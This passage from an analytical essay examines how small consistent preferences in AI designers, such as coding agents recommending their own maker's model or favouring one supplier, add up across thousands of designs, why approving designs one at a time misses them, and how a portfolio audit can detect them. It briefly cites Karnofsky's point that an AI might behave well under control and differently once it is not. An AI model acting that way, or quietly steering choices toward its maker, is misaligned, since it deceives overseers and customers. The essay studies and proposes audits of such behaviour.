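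*What Kimi K3 & GLM-5.2 Actually Choose* (2026), a later survey by Ong and Vikati, compared Claude Code with the coding agents of two Chinese companies, Moonshot and Z.ai. They asked 60 questions in English and the same 60 in Chinese. Some were about which company's AI model to build into a program. Claude Code recommended Anthropic's model in all 60 of its answers to those questions, whereas neither Chinese agent ever made its own company's model its main recommendation in English. In Chinese, Moonshot's agent did so in 56.7% of answers and Z.ai's in 48.3%. Each model ran inside its own company's agent software, whose hidden instructions could explain some of these results.

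The change of language affected which suppliers the agents recommended, as well as their opinions of their makers. Chinese suppliers appeared among the main recommendations in about 1% of the Moonshot agent's English answers and 32.5% of its Chinese ones. Much of that difference is sensible, since some Western services are hard to reach or pay for from China. But an investigator who tested only in English would get the wrong rate for many customers.

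### More variety in real projects

The strongest evidence against narrow defaults comes from agents' work in real software projects. *A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (Twist and Zhang, 2026) examined 26,760 pull requests, which are proposed sets of edits that a project's maintainers can accept or reject. The requests came from five coding agents, including Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, and covered 1,832 projects and four groups of programming languages. The agents' edits brought in at least one library in 7,888 of the requests, and across these they used 3,988 different external packages, meaning libraries that do not come with the language.

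That is far more variety than the 32 to 39 libraries per model in the laboratory tasks. The difference is partly due to scale, since the larger figure covers five agents and several languages, while each laboratory figure covers a single model using only Python. But it remains large for Python alone, where 1,914 requests brought in 948 different external packages. An agent sees a whole project, while a model in the laboratory tasks reads only a paragraph of instructions, and Twist and Zhang suggest that this additional context encourages a wider choice of libraries.

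However, the agents had not freely chosen most of these packages. Only 345 of the 26,760 requests, or 1.3%, added a new package to the project's list of dependencies. In most of the others, the agent probably used something that the project's developers had selected earlier, so much of the variety comes from the developers' choices. The low figure is also evidence against the importance of tilts. If agents work mostly on existing projects, they seldom get to choose a supplier, and even a strong default has little effect. The 2,000 pumping stations are more like new software projects, where these choices have not yet been made.

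The 345 requests that did add packages are therefore the most informative. They made 2,128 additions of 1,119 different packages. In Python, even the most frequently added package, a tool for fetching web pages, appeared in only 24 of 200 requests. This suggests that agents do not add the same few packages everywhere. Twist and Zhang note that much of the variety comes from a few requests that set up entire new projects and added many packages at once.

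A designer could use a wide variety of packages overall and still favor the same one for each kind of task. A web shop needs a payment service and a weather program does not, so a designer could use a thousand different packages across its projects and still choose the same payment service every time. To detect this, an investigator would have to sort the requests by task, separate the five agents, and compare each one's choices with those of people working on similar projects. Twist and Zhang had no such human baseline.

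Only accepted designs count towards a tilt. Pull requests in real projects show which changes were accepted, whereas VIBENCH and the other laboratory experiments counted every program that a model wrote. Maintainers accepted 72.5% of all the agents' pull requests, but 57.4% of those that added a package. New packages may have made maintainers more cautious, or the larger requests that tend to contain them may have had more faults. If customers often reject or change an unexpected service, the tilt in the software they run is smaller than the tilt in what the models produce.

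### From code to physical designs

All of these measurements come from software, and they may be a poor guide to chips, buildings or machine parts. An investigator could use the same method in those fields, for example by having an AI design the same pumping station a hundred times and checking which components appear in the parts lists. But the popularity of certain tools in public code probably explains some of the defaults in software, and an AI that designs pumping stations may have far fewer published examples to learn from. Its choices also depend on what local suppliers stock and on building rules, which can differ between countries. These constraints might leave the AI less room to favor particular components, or they might only make it harder to find a fair comparison.

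## When small tilts add up and when they stay small

Premise 3, that the effects of a tilt add up over many designs, is easy to defend as a matter of counting. But whether the surplus of custom controllers then grows, levels off or disappears depends on how people respond to the designs already in use.

### Why consistency matters

If a designer tossed a coin to choose the controller for each of the 2,000 stations, the number of custom controllers would rarely be exactly 1,000. The standard deviation of that number is $\sqrt{Np(1-p)}$, where *N* is the number of stations and *p* is the probability of a custom controller. With *N* = 2,000 and *p* = 0.5, it is √500, or about 22. The AI designer's tilt of five percentage points adds 0.05*N* custom controllers, or 100.

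| Stations | Extra custom controllers from the tilt | Standard deviation from chance |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 2 |
| 100 | 5 | 5 |
| 2,000 | 100 | 22 |
| 200,000 | 10,000 | 224 |

Going from 2,000 stations to 200,000 multiplies the tilt's total effect by 100 but chance variation by only 10. Below about 100 stations, chance variation is larger than the tilt's effect.

Engineering firms have habits too, but a crowd of firms with different habits behaves more like the coin. Suppose 50 firms design 40 stations each, and each firm leans five points towards either custom or standard controllers, independently of the others. On average, each firm adds two custom controllers to the national total or takes two away. Most of these differences cancel, leaving a typical combined effect of 2 × √50, or about 14 controllers. A single AI designer with the same lean across all 2,000 stations would move the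 total by 100 on average. The firms' habits would cancel less if most of their engineers had trained at the same college.

The figure of 100 also depends on the AI designer getting all 2,000 jobs. If it got only a fifth of them, its tilt would add 20 custom controllers nationally, which is less than the ordinary variation from chance.

### Adding and compounding

In these calculations, no station affects the next one. The AI designer's custom share therefore stays at 55% from 2,000 stations to two million, although the number of extra controllers keeps growing. With feedback, the share can grow too, because designs already in use make people or AI designers more likely to choose similar ones next.

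The effect is easiest to calculate with odds, meaning the number of custom controllers for each standard one. A share of 50% gives odds of 1, and the AI designer's 55% gives odds of 55/45, or about 1.22. Suppose that a designer with no preference would reproduce the previous generation's share exactly, while the AI designer multiplies the previous odds by 1.22. After *k* generations:

$$\text{odds}_k=1.22^k,\qquad \text{share}_k=\frac{1.22^k}{1+1.22^k}$$

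The custom share rises from 50% to 55% in the first generation and 60% in the second. It reaches 73% after five generations and about 88% after ten.

This result depends on several strong assumptions: the same AI designer does every job in every generation, its lean stays equally strong, and custom controllers don't become scarcer or more expensive as they spread. If each pumping station lasts thirty years, the share would take ten generations, or three centuries, to reach 88%. A software library, or an AI designer's own catalogue of past designs, could go through ten generations in a few years.

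Feedback can also be partial. Let *x* be the natural logarithm of the odds, which is zero when the share is 50%. The AI designer adds about 0.20 to *x* in each generation, and a fraction *f* of the previous value carries over:

$$x_{k+1}=f\,x_k+0.20$$

With *f* = 0 there is no feedback, and with *f* = 1 the tilt compounds fully. A negative *f* means people react against whatever has become common, perhaps because the technicians who service it are overworked and charge more.

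| Fraction carried over (*f*) | Custom share after ten generations | Long-run share |
|---|---|---|
| −1/2 | 53% | 53% |
| 0 | 55% | 55% |
| 1/2 | 60% | 60% |
| 4/5 | 71% | 73% |
| 1 | 88% | approaches 100% |

The share levels off unless feedback is full. If half carries over, the share stops at about 60%, the level a designer with a ten-point tilt would reach without feedback. A steady push in the other direction can also hold the share down. A price advantage for standard controllers that multiplied the odds by 0.82 in each generation would cancel the tilt.

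### How an early lead can grow

W. Brian Arthur's *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983) explains why some technologies take over a market while others share it. In his model, two equally common types of customer arrive in random order and choose between technologies A and B. One type starts with a preference for A and the other for B. If a technology's value doesn't depend on how many people already use it, each customer follows their own preference. A's lead or deficit then typically grows only as the square root of the number of customers, so A's market share settles at one half.

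The result changes if a technology becomes more valuable with use, which economists call increasing returns. This can happen because users discover faults, engineers improve the product, and more people learn to repair it. *Path Dependence*, an encyclopedia entry by Puffert, illustrates Arthur's model with numbers. At first, a customer's preferred technology is worth 10 to them and the other is worth 8. Every ten earlier adoptions of a technology make it worth 1 more to everybody. Once A is more than 20 adoptions ahead, it is worth more even to customers who initially preferred B, so everyone chooses A from then on and the market is locked in.

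With equal numbers of both types, A and B are equally likely to win. Arthur noted that unequal numbers make the process drift in one direction, and a tilt has the same effect. If each early choice goes to A with probability *p*, the chance that A gets *L* adoptions ahead before B does is:

$$P(\text{A wins})=\frac{1}{1+\left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^{L}}$$

For *p* = 0.55 and *L* = 21, A wins more than 98% of the time, and winning takes about 200 adoptions on average, so a five-point tilt would almost always decide the whole market. If a lead of three were enough to win, the same tilt would raise A's chance only from 50% to about 65%.

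Arthur assumed that the benefits of wider use keep growing. He found that if they level off, both technologies can keep a share of the market. Some technologies become less attractive as they spread. For example, hydroelectric power gets more expensive once engineers have used the best dam sites. In that case customers switch to whichever technology is behind, and a tilt can produce only a limited number of extra adoptions, however large the market grows.

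The need for compatibility can turn one designer's habit into a standard, as it did with railway gauge, the distance between the rails. Puffert recounts that the engineer George Stephenson had worked on a coal tramway near Newcastle with a gauge of 4 feet 8½ inches, and he kept that gauge for the Liverpool and Manchester Railway, which opened in 1830. A rival team for the contract had proposed 5 feet 6 inches. Many early railways copied Stephenson's line, and later ones usually matched the tracks they connected to, even when their engineers preferred a different gauge. More than half of the world's railway routes now use his gauge, although most engineering opinion has favoured a broader one.

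Formal standards could do the same for pumping stations. If most stations already kept their logs in one format, a committee writing a national standard would have good reason to adopt that format. Designers who preferred another would then have to use the standard one.

Feedback can also stay local. Puffert describes farmers who want to control pests with predatory insects but can't, because chemicals drift over from neighbouring fields and kill the insects. Each farmer has a reason to do what the neighbours do, so different districts can settle on different methods. New pests or resistance to a chemical have sometimes upset these arrangements.

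### Popular technologies and AI models

AI coding systems may add another source of feedback, because they can be better at using technologies that are already popular. Gu, Liang and colleagues tested this idea in *The Matthew Effect of AI Programming Assistants* (2025), whose title refers to the tendency of the rich to get richer. They asked five models to solve 3,011 puzzles from LeetCode, a website for practising programming, in each of nine languages. LeetCode's automatic judge accepted 79.8% of DeepSeek-V3's first attempts in Python, but only 24.3% in Erlang and 20.8% in Racket, which have far fewer users. Gemini 2.5 Flash solved 38 of the puzzles in Erlang, and 2,824 of its other Erlang programs contained errors that prevented them from running.

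Popularity explains only part of the pattern. DeepSeek-V3 solved 76.8% of the puzzles in Go and 71.2% in Rust, which Gu and colleagues class as less popular languages, but 67.8% in C, the third most popular language in the index they used. They report an average gap of 44.8 points between DeepSeek-V3's results in popular and less popular languages, but their figures for the individual languages give a gap of only 28 points, nearly all of it due to Erlang and Racket. An AI designer may therefore have a strong reason to avoid a rare technology but little reason to avoid a moderately popular one.

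The difference also affected larger programs. Gu and colleagues had AI coding tools build applications with popular and specialised sets of technologies, while a person helped only by passing error messages back to the tool. Applications built with the popular sets typically needed one or two rounds of correction, compared with five to ten for the specialised ones. A customer who wants working software quickly has a practical reason to choose the popular set, even if the specialised one would suit the job better.

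Popularity matters much less among competing Python libraries. In *Rethinking Technology Stack Selection with AI Coding Proficiency*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) define a technology's "AI coding proficiency" as how well a given model can use it to write good code. They collected 25,500 programs that six models wrote using 170 libraries, and scored them for qualities such as correctness, reliability and ease of maintenance. Another AI model judged some of these qualities, so its preferences may have influenced the scores.

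In one example, GPT-4o wrote a program to convert a map from one coordinate system to another. The program scored 90.3 out of 100 with the GDAL library and 48.8 with Shapely, a similar library. But only 11.2% of comparisons between competing libraries showed a significant difference, and the more popular library scored higher in just 57.4% of pairs. Giving the model a worked example narrowed the average gap by up to 45%, so a library's supporters can reduce its disadvantage by publishing good examples.

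Retraining could make these differences compound. If a model writes better Python than Erlang, programmers who rely on it may start more projects in Python. They publish some of that code, companies train new models on it, and the new models may become even better at Python. Gu and colleagues measured only the difference in performance and leave open whether AI adds to the advantages that popular languages already had. Zhang and colleagues did not follow libraries through repeated rounds of adoption and retraining. Neither study provides a value of *f* for the compounding calculation, so the 88% share is an illustration rather than a forecast.

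### Did the wrong keyboard win?

An early choice can persist because it is good, so persistence alone is not evidence of harm. Economists have argued for decades about whether the QWERTY keyboard survived despite a better alternative. *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David, 1985) made it the best-known example of a standard that owes its position to history. In Puffert's summary of David's account, typing schools first taught eight-finger touch-typing on QWERTY machines. Offices bought QWERTY because trained typists knew it, and new typists learned it because offices had it. This feedback kept out the Dvorak keyboard of the 1930s, which David considered faster.

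Much of the dispute concerns how much faster the Dvorak keyboard was. According to the Library of Congress (2023), a U.S. Navy test reported that typists' production rose by about 74% after some training on it. But August Dvorak was himself a Navy commander whose job was to speed up the Navy's work. In 1956 the General Services Administration, which handles supplies for the U.S. government, announced its own experiment, and a few months later it decided to keep QWERTY.

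Liebowitz and Margolis (1990), in *The Fable of the Keys*, found "virtually no evidence" that QWERTY was inferior. They argued that the dramatic results for Dvorak came from dubious experiments, and cited ergonomic studies that put its advantage at 2% to 6% at most. Puffert cites a later estimate of about 10% by the ergonomics expert Donald Norman, but accepts that the benefits of switching would not cover the cost of retraining. Kay (2013), in *Lock in, Path Dependence, and the Internationalization of QWERTY*, goes further and argues that QWERTY and its foreign variants were highly efficient solutions to the problems of their own users and machines.

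QWERTY is therefore weak evidence that feedback can trap people in a much worse choice. It is better evidence that an early choice can outlast the conditions that produced it, which is all premise 3 needs. Liebowitz and Margolis have little objection to this weaker claim. In *Typing Errors* (1996), a popular version of their case published in Reason, they accept that the past influences the future but dispute that people get locked in to choices that no longer suit them. Even if two keyboards are equally good, which one wins still matters to their makers.

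Britain's small coal wagons are a stronger example of costly lock-in. Puffert cites the historian Peter Scott, who estimated that larger, modern wagons under the railways' control would have cut operating costs by about 56%. But no single owner could profitably make the change alone. Coal companies owned many of the old wagons and had legal rights to compensation, and the railways would have saved little until they had replaced a large proportion of the wagons. The small wagons stayed in use until the government nationalised the railways and the mines after the Second World War.

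### Objections

Competition might correct a bad default before it spreads. Puffert gives an example in which technology A is worth 10 to its first user and B only 4, but B improves faster and overtakes A after 30 adoptions. Customers who arrive one at a time and consider only their own benefit will all choose A. Liebowitz and Margolis reply that a company that owns B can sell it below cost at first and recover the money later. This is a good answer for branded valves, whose makers can cut prices and advertise, but it is less convincing for a log format that nobody owns. Competition also has nothing to correct if two controllers are equally good. *QWERTY, Lock-In and Path Dependence* points out that a better technology will replace one already in use only if the long-term gain exceeds the cost of switching. Competition should therefore protect new stations better than existing ones.

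Tilts in different properties may also offset one another. An AI designer might choose controllers that take longer to service but pipes that take less time. Suppose 25 such choices each add or save 100 hours of work for a region's technicians. If the directions are random, the typical net effect is 100 × √25, or 500 hours, compared with 2,500 if they all point the same way. Offsetting is least reliable when the tilts have a common cause, such as the tendency of the coding agents in VIBENCH to stay with one provider throughout a project. Many effects can't cancel at all. For example, the maker of a rejected valve gains nothing when the designer favours another company's pipes.

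New model versions can reverse a default, as when Claude Code switched from Prisma to Drizzle. The library that worked better changed with the model in 86% of the pairs that Zhang, Jiang and colleagues compared, though they compared models from different families more than successive versions. If ten versions of a designer each drew up 2,000 pumping stations, with a five-point tilt in a random direction each time, the typical net effect would be about 316 controllers, rather than the 1,000 expected if every version tilted the same way. But tilts cancel like this only if the versions are independent and feedback is weak. Retraining on earlier designs could pass a tilt on to the next version. In the example of Arthur's model, the winning technology needed only about 200 adoptions on average, so the first version would usually have settled the market before the second arrived.

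Many tilts can accumulate without doing harm. In *code_transformed*, Xu, Huang and colleagues (2025) examined code from 22,074 software projects linked to research papers. Programmers can join the words in a name with underscores, as in "max_length", a style that AI models tend to use more than people do. The share of Python function names in this style rose from 40.7% in early 2023 to 49.8% in the third quarter of 2025. Xu and colleagues think AI probably accelerated the change, but some of these trends had started earlier, and they did not measure how much of the code came from AI. Even if AI caused the whole increase, the programs would work just as well, and few people would have reason to care.

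A small shift in controller orders could be equally unimportant, unless it crosses a threshold. Suppose the 2,000 towns all order in one year, and a single company makes the standard controller and needs 950 orders a year to keep its factory open. With human firms, it would expect 1,000 orders, and orders would fall below 950 by chance about one year in 80. With the AI designer, it would expect 900 and fall short almost every year. If it needed only 800 orders, the factory would stay open in either case.

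## Why approving designs one at a time can miss a pattern

If the maker of the standard controller needs 950 orders a year and can expect only 900, its factory will probably close. None of the 2,000 officials who approve the stations could learn this from the plans they review. According to premise 4, this is usual, because approving designs one at a time does not reveal a tilt across them. It might fail to reveal one for three separate reasons, which need different remedies.

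### Unmeasured, within tolerance, or only in the total

Sometimes nobody measures the property, as with the controller in the towns' twelve tests. One more test would measure it, but somebody would have to think of it.

Officials may also measure a property and accept any value within a range. Suppose each station may draw up to 40 kilowatts with all its pumps running. The firms' stations draw 36 on average and the AI designer's draw 39, and all of them pass. But heavy rain starts the pumps in many towns at once, and across 2,000 stations the difference adds up to 6,000 kilowatts that the electricity network must supply during the storm. A designer can consistently favor one end of the permitted range, just as it can favor one controller. Lowering the limit to 36 would be a clumsy way to bring the average down, because it would also reject about half of the firms' own stations.

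Other properties, such as market share or a common point of failure, don't belong to any single design. Suppose that every controller gets the time of day from an internet server, that any such server fails on one day in 1,000, and that a station stops without it. If each town used a different server, about two of the 2,000 stations would be out of action on an average day, and hardly ever more than ten. If they all used the same server, all 2,000 stations would be out of action on one day in 1,000 and none on the other days. The average is two a day in both cases. Each town's risk is also the same, so even a perfect test of one station couldn't show whether the towns shared a server.

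The difference lies in how strongly the failures go together. If each of *n* stations fails with probability *p*, and any two failures have correlation *ρ*, the variance of the share that fails is:

$$p(1-p)\left(\rho+\frac{1-\rho}{n}\right)$$

If the towns use separate servers, *ρ* is 0 and the variance shrinks towards zero as more towns join, but if they all share one server, *ρ* is 1 and the variance stays the same.

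Nagaraj and Lee (2026) reach a similar result for a fleet of AI agents built on one model in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*. Separate errors average out as the fleet grows, but a fault in the shared model leaves a minimum level of risk however many agents there are. The paper is preliminary and its numbers are only illustrative. It also concerns systems that act on their own, and its strongest results assume that a reviewer cannot stop an irreversible action, whereas an official here can stop any pumping station but has no reason to.

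### How little one station reveals

Suppose an official wonders whether the AI designer has the five-point tilt or none, and starts with even odds. She opens the cabinet and identifies the controller without error. If it is custom, she should multiply the odds of a tilt by:

$$\frac{P(\text{custom}\mid\text{tilted})}{P(\text{custom}\mid\text{not tilted})}=\frac{0.55}{0.50}=1.1$$

Her probability rises from 50% to about 52%. If the controller is standard, the ratio is 0.45/0.50, or 0.9, and her probability falls to about 47%. A more skilled inspector would do no better, because there is nothing more to find out about the controller. By contrast, if a station must move 500 cubic metres an hour and moves only 300, a single measurement is enough to show that it falls short.

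Even a large tilt can be impossible to detect from a single design. Suppose a designer always uses the same make of valve, though nobody knows which, while the firms divide their orders equally among ten makes. The first station gives an official no evidence of this, because whatever make he finds, the chance of it was one in ten whether the designer or a firm chose it. Finding the same make at a second station multiplies the odds that the designer never varies by ten, because such a designer is certain to repeat the make and a firm has only a one in ten chance of doing so. Two officials who had each seen one station would have good reason to be suspicious if they compared notes, though neither would alone.

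Town officials rarely compare notes on these designs. A town may order a pumping station once in thirty years, its plans may be confidential, and each official is responsible for only one town's sewage. The evidence is overwhelming once somebody collects it, since multiplying the ratios for 1,100 custom and 900 standard controllers gives odds of about 22,000 to 1 in favour of a tilt towards custom ones. A smaller tilt would take more designs to detect. An inspection company that worked for hundreds of towns could easily collect this evidence, but only if it counted things that no customer had asked it to check.

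### Small decisions, switches and dials

Economists and philosophers have long studied series of steps that look acceptable one at a time. In 1966 the economist Alfred E. Kahn called one version "the tyranny of small decisions". His example was the passenger railway to Ithaca, New York (recounted in Futility Closet's *A Closed Road*, 2016). The railway was the only way to reach the town in all weather, but it was slow and uncomfortable, so people went by car, bus or plane when they could. The line lost money and closed in May 1959, which dismayed the people who had stopped using it. Kahn pointed out that a hundred customers' small choices can add up to a large decision that they would not necessarily have voted for. He suggested asking how much each resident would have pledged every year, in prepaid tickets, to keep the trains running. If the total was more than they spent on tickets, the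 market had failed them.

The towns are in much the same position as Kahn's travellers. Each town makes one small purchase, the controller maker has to make one large decision about its factory, and nobody asks the towns whether they want standard controllers to remain available. But Kahn's travellers chose for themselves between the car and the train and had no common adviser. A closer parallel would be a travel agent who booked every journey in Ithaca and sent slightly more people by car than would have chosen to drive.

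In *Reasons and Persons*, the philosopher Derek Parfit (1984) asks whether an act can be wrong if nobody can notice its effects. He imagines a thousand torturers, each with one victim. Each torturer turns a switch a thousand times. No single turn makes a difference that the victim can feel, but together the turns cause severe pain. Parfit then changes the procedure so that each torturer presses a button that turns the switch once on each of the thousand machines. The victims suffer as much as before, though no torturer has made anybody's pain noticeably worse. Parfit called them the Harmless Torturers and thought that they acted just as wrongly as before.

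An AI designer resembles a torturer under the old procedure, because it takes all the small steps itself. The officials are more like the Harmless Torturers, because each adds an unnoticeable amount to a total that may be large. The comparison is unfair to both the designer and the officials, because every turn of a switch pushes towards harm, while a custom controller may be the better choice for its town. Unlike the torturers, the officials also don't know what they are part of.

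Parfit also examined the reasoning that makes such steps look harmless, using an example in which people pour pints of water into a cart for a thousand thirsty men to share. Each pint gives each man a thousandth of a pint, which is too little for him to notice. The reasoning depends on two assumptions. The first is that thirst cannot become less painful unless the sufferer notices. The second is that if one state is at least as bad as another, and that one is at least as bad as a third, then the first is at least as bad as the third. Together, they imply that a man who drinks a whole pint suffers at least as much as he would have with a tenth of one. Parfit avoided this absurd conclusion by accepting that pain can change by amounts too small to notice.

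The pumping stations involve no paradox, because each official certifies only that a station is good enough for one town. All 2,000 certifications are true, but together they don't establish that the stations are good enough for the country as a whole.

Parfit first explained what the torturers do wrong by appealing to what they do together, but he later withdrew the claim that such an appeal is ever necessary. In a rough draft, *What We Together Do* (Parfit, 1988), he argued that each person should do whatever has the best expected effects, multiplying each possible effect by its probability. An official could in principle apply this to the controller factory. With the AI designer at work, there is roughly a 1 in 700 chance that one town's order decides whether the factory gets 950 orders or 949. If closure would cost the country £7 million, the official should count about £10,000 against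 a custom controller. She could therefore take the aggregate into account while approving one design, but only if she knew the factory's break-even point and the habits of the other 1,999 towns, which the plans don't include.

In *The Puzzle of the Self-Torturer*, Warren Quinn (1993) describes a man who wears a device that passes an electric current through his body, with a dial that goes from 0 to 1,000. Once a week he may try out all the settings, and then he must choose for himself whether to stay where he was or move up by one for $10,000. He can never go back down. He can't feel the difference between neighbouring settings, so it always seems worth taking the money, yet by the end he would be in so much pain that, as White (2017) puts the case, he would return all $10 million to turn the device off. His preferences form a loop, because he prefers each setting to the one below it but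 also prefers 0 to 1,000. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) treats this as one of several ways in which a series of choices can serve a person's concerns badly, even when each choice seems to serve them.

Quinn's rule against turning back fits equipment that lasts thirty years fairly well. His puzzle also shows how every step can look acceptable compared with the previous one, even when the result would look bad compared with the start. But the self-torturer can use his weekly trial to compare his situation with the start, while the towns have no such trial and no single town experiences the combined effect of all the designs.

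Sergio Tenenbaum and Diana Raffman's solution may be more useful here than the puzzle. They apply ordinary reasoning about means and ends to "vague projects", which are not completed at any definite moment. A comfortable life would be an example, since no single setting of the dial ruins it. Keeping several makers of controllers in business would be a similar project for a country, because no single order decides the outcome. But someone whose responsibility extends beyond a single town has to adopt the project.

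### Laws that look at the total

The ecologist William Odum applied Kahn's idea to land in *Environmental Degradation and the Tyranny of Small Decisions* (1982). Connecticut and Massachusetts lost almost half of their coastal marshland between 1950 and 1970 as hundreds of small tracts were converted. Odum noted that nobody had planned this loss, and he thought the public would probably have voted to keep the marshland.

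Environmental law partly addresses this problem through cumulative-effects review. In 1978, the U.S. Council on Environmental Quality issued regulations that required federal agencies to consider a project's effects together with those of other past, present and reasonably foreseeable projects, whoever was responsible for them. The Council dropped this requirement in 2020, restored it in 2022 and withdrew all its regulations in 2025, leaving agencies to follow their own procedures. Also in 2025, the U.S. Supreme Court ruled in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* that an agency approving a railway in Utah did not have to study the oil drilling and refining that the line might encourage, since those were separate projects. European Union law is firmer on protected natural sites, where the Habitats Directive requires authorities to assess a project both individually and in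 combination with others.

We can't easily tell how much land such reviews have saved, because nobody knows what people would have built without them. Their obvious weakness is that an agency usually considers the total only when somebody applies to build something more, which is nearly always a small addition to what is already there. Odum expected little from higher authorities for a different reason. He thought they got caught up in their own procedures and left the decisions to lower levels by default, while politicians found it easier to rule on one tract of land than to plan for a region.

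Competition law has to deal with companies that buy many rivals, each too small to matter alone. This is closer to the case of an AI designer, since one party is behind the whole series. Under the 2023 U.S. merger guidelines, the authorities may examine such a series as a whole. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law, kept the guidelines in force after the change of administration in 2025. In 2023 the FTC sued U.S. Anesthesia Partners and its private-equity backer, Welsh Carson, over a series of purchases of anaesthesia practices in Texas. A federal judge dismissed Welsh Carson from the case in 2024 but let the claims against U.S. Anesthesia Partners proceed, and Welsh Carson later accepted restrictions in a settlement with the FTC. The law could therefore address the pattern, but only about a decade after the purchases began.

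Rules on which deals a company must report can also miss a series of deals. The EU's merger regulation adds deals together if the same parties make them within two years, so it misses a company that buys from ten different sellers. Australia's system, compulsory since January 2026, counts a buyer's acquisitions of similar businesses over three years. A pumping-station regulator could copy that idea by counting each designer's stations over several years. The regulator would still need to decide what to count, because a choice of controller is one line in a parts list, not a recorded event with a price like a purchase.

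EU digital law has a broader category, systemic risk, but it does not fit AI designers well. In *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026) note that the AI Act identifies this risk mainly by the amount of computing used in training, with a threshold of 10²⁵ operations. They object that this may overlook smaller systems on which critical infrastructure depends. An AI designer could fall well below the threshold and still design every pumping station in a country. The Digital Services Act uses reach instead, and places duties on platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Reach is a better guide to the effects of a tilt, but a design service is not a platform, and one that serves 2,000 towns would have far fewer than 45 million users.

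### In defence of approving designs one at a time

The simplest reply to premise 4 is that customers can add a property to their criteria as soon as somebody names it. The coding agents in VIBENCH hardly ever chose their affiliated provider when the customer's list of suggestions left it out, so a town that cares which controller it gets can probably get the one it wants by adding a sentence to its criteria.

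Extending the criteria can cover unmeasured properties that somebody has thought of and, more crudely, values within tolerance. Properties of the total are harder to cover, because no official can check one station against a rule that half of all stations should have standard controllers. A regulator could instead have each town draw lots for the type of controller to require. Each official could then check a single design against the town's result, and the national share would be close to half. But the regulator would first have to know that the share mattered and decide what it should be, so the officials approving individual designs would be enforcing a decision the regulator had already made.

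Towns could also require standard parts. Requiring a standard controller at every station would completely remove the tilt in controllers and make repairs easier to find. But it would also force a standard controller on awkward sites where a custom one works better. And if only one company makes the standard part, the rule would give it all 2,000 orders and create a common point of failure, as the time server did. Requiring standard connections, so that controllers from several makers fit the same cabinet, avoids both problems. The designer then chooses among the makers, though, and its choices may lean towards one of them. Each new requirement reduces the designer's freedom without eliminating it.

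The most general defence is that engineering faults usually come to light. Karnofsky's *AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure* gives the example of cars, which companies crash test and drivers try out on quiet roads. If a fault still gets through, the worst case tends to be a handful of accidents followed by a recall. This is a strong argument about defects, and there is no reason to think it is weaker for an AI-designed pump. If custom controllers broke down more often, towns would find out and stop accepting them.

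A tilt need not involve any fault. All 1,100 custom controllers may work perfectly, leaving nothing to recall. Trouble could still appear in use, for instance when the last technicians who know the standard part retire, but by then the stations have been built. A common point of failure, such as a shared time server, does become obvious, but only when it fails.

Karnofsky says tests of AI may be less reliable than tests of cars, partly because an AI might behave well while people are in control and differently once they are not, which earlier tests would not reveal. Early tests can also miss an AI designer's cumulative influence when its behaviour never changes. If a designer chose custom controllers for 55% of its first 20 stations and 55% of the next 2,000, its early customers could have tested it honestly and thoroughly and still had no warning, because 20 stations are too few to affect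 the factory.

Per-design approval therefore does what most towns want from it, and with little extra work it could also help reveal patterns across stations. The officials are the only people who look inside every station. If each official recorded the make of the controller, the valves and the time server, even when no test required it, someone else could count how often each make appears.

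## Testing a whole portfolio of designs for a tilt

Once officials record which controller each station contains, somebody can do a portfolio audit, which means collecting the records and testing them for a tilt. The auditor needs only a list of the AI designer's choices and a fair comparison, and doesn't have to see inside the designer or know why it makes those choices.

### A worked audit

Before counting anything, the auditor writes down the property she will test (here, the custom controller) and the reference group (here, the established engineering firms). If she picked the group after seeing the count, she could choose which tilt to report, since the four earlier comparisons for the same 2,000 stations ranged from −5 to +35 points.

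She then matches the tasks by dropping any station whose town specified the controller and sorting the rest by type of site. Suppose that 500 of the 2,000 sites are awkward and 1,500 are simple, and that the firms choose custom controllers at the earlier rates of 80% and 40%. The firms would have put custom controllers in 400 + 600 = 1,000 stations. The AI designer put them in 425 awkward stations (85%) and 675 simple ones (45%), or 1,100 altogether, so its tilt is five points at both types of site.

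Somebody also has to label each controller as custom or standard, which is harder than it sounds. VIBENCH needed only the names of online services in computer code, yet the two researchers who labelled 400 programs for Catal and colleagues at first disagreed on 27 of them.

Random labelling errors make a tilt look smaller. If a script mislabels 5% of all controllers, whoever designed them, the AI designer's measured share falls from 55% to 54.5%, while the firms' share stays at 50%. Errors that affect only one designer are more dangerous because they can make a tilt appear where there is none. If an AI designer with no tilt gives its standard controllers unfamiliar names, and the script mistakes 5% of them for custom ones, the designer will appear to have a tilt of 2.5 points. To guard against this, the auditor can have people check a random sample without telling them who drew each design.

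Finally, she estimates the tilt and its uncertainty. With 1,100 custom controllers in 2,000 stations, the 95% confidence interval for the designer's long-run rate is 52.8% to 57.2%, so the tilt is probably between 2.8 and 7.2 percentage points. This is more useful than saying the tilt is "statistically significant", because it can be compared with the 950 orders the maker of the standard controller needs from the next 2,000 stations. Even at 52.8%, the maker could expect only about 944.

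### How many designs are enough

An auditor can make two kinds of mistake, reporting a tilt that doesn't exist or missing one that does. By convention, many researchers accept a 5% chance of the first mistake (the significance level) and want at least an 80% chance of avoiding the second (the power). If the auditor knows that the firms' rate is 50% and wants to detect a rate of 55%, the number of designs she needs is:

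$$n=\left(\frac{1.96\sqrt{0.5\times0.5}+0.84\sqrt{0.55\times0.45}}{0.05}\right)^2\approx 780$$

The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. Across 780 stations, a designer that matched the firms' rate would average 390 custom controllers and would seldom reach 418 by chance. The AI designer would average 429 and would reach 418 about four times in five.

Detecting a ten-point tilt takes about 190 designs, but detecting a one-point tilt takes about 19,600, nearly ten times the number of stations the AI designer has supplied.

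The calculation also assumes that the auditor already knows the firms' rate. If she has to estimate it from a sample of their work, she needs about 1,565 designs from the firms and as many from the AI designer. She needs fewer if she commissions firms to design pumping stations for the same sites as the AI designer. If the two sides would choose the same type of controller at three-quarters of the sites, about 780 pairs are enough, but she would have to pay the firms for 780 designs that nobody intends to build.

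### Searching a thousand properties

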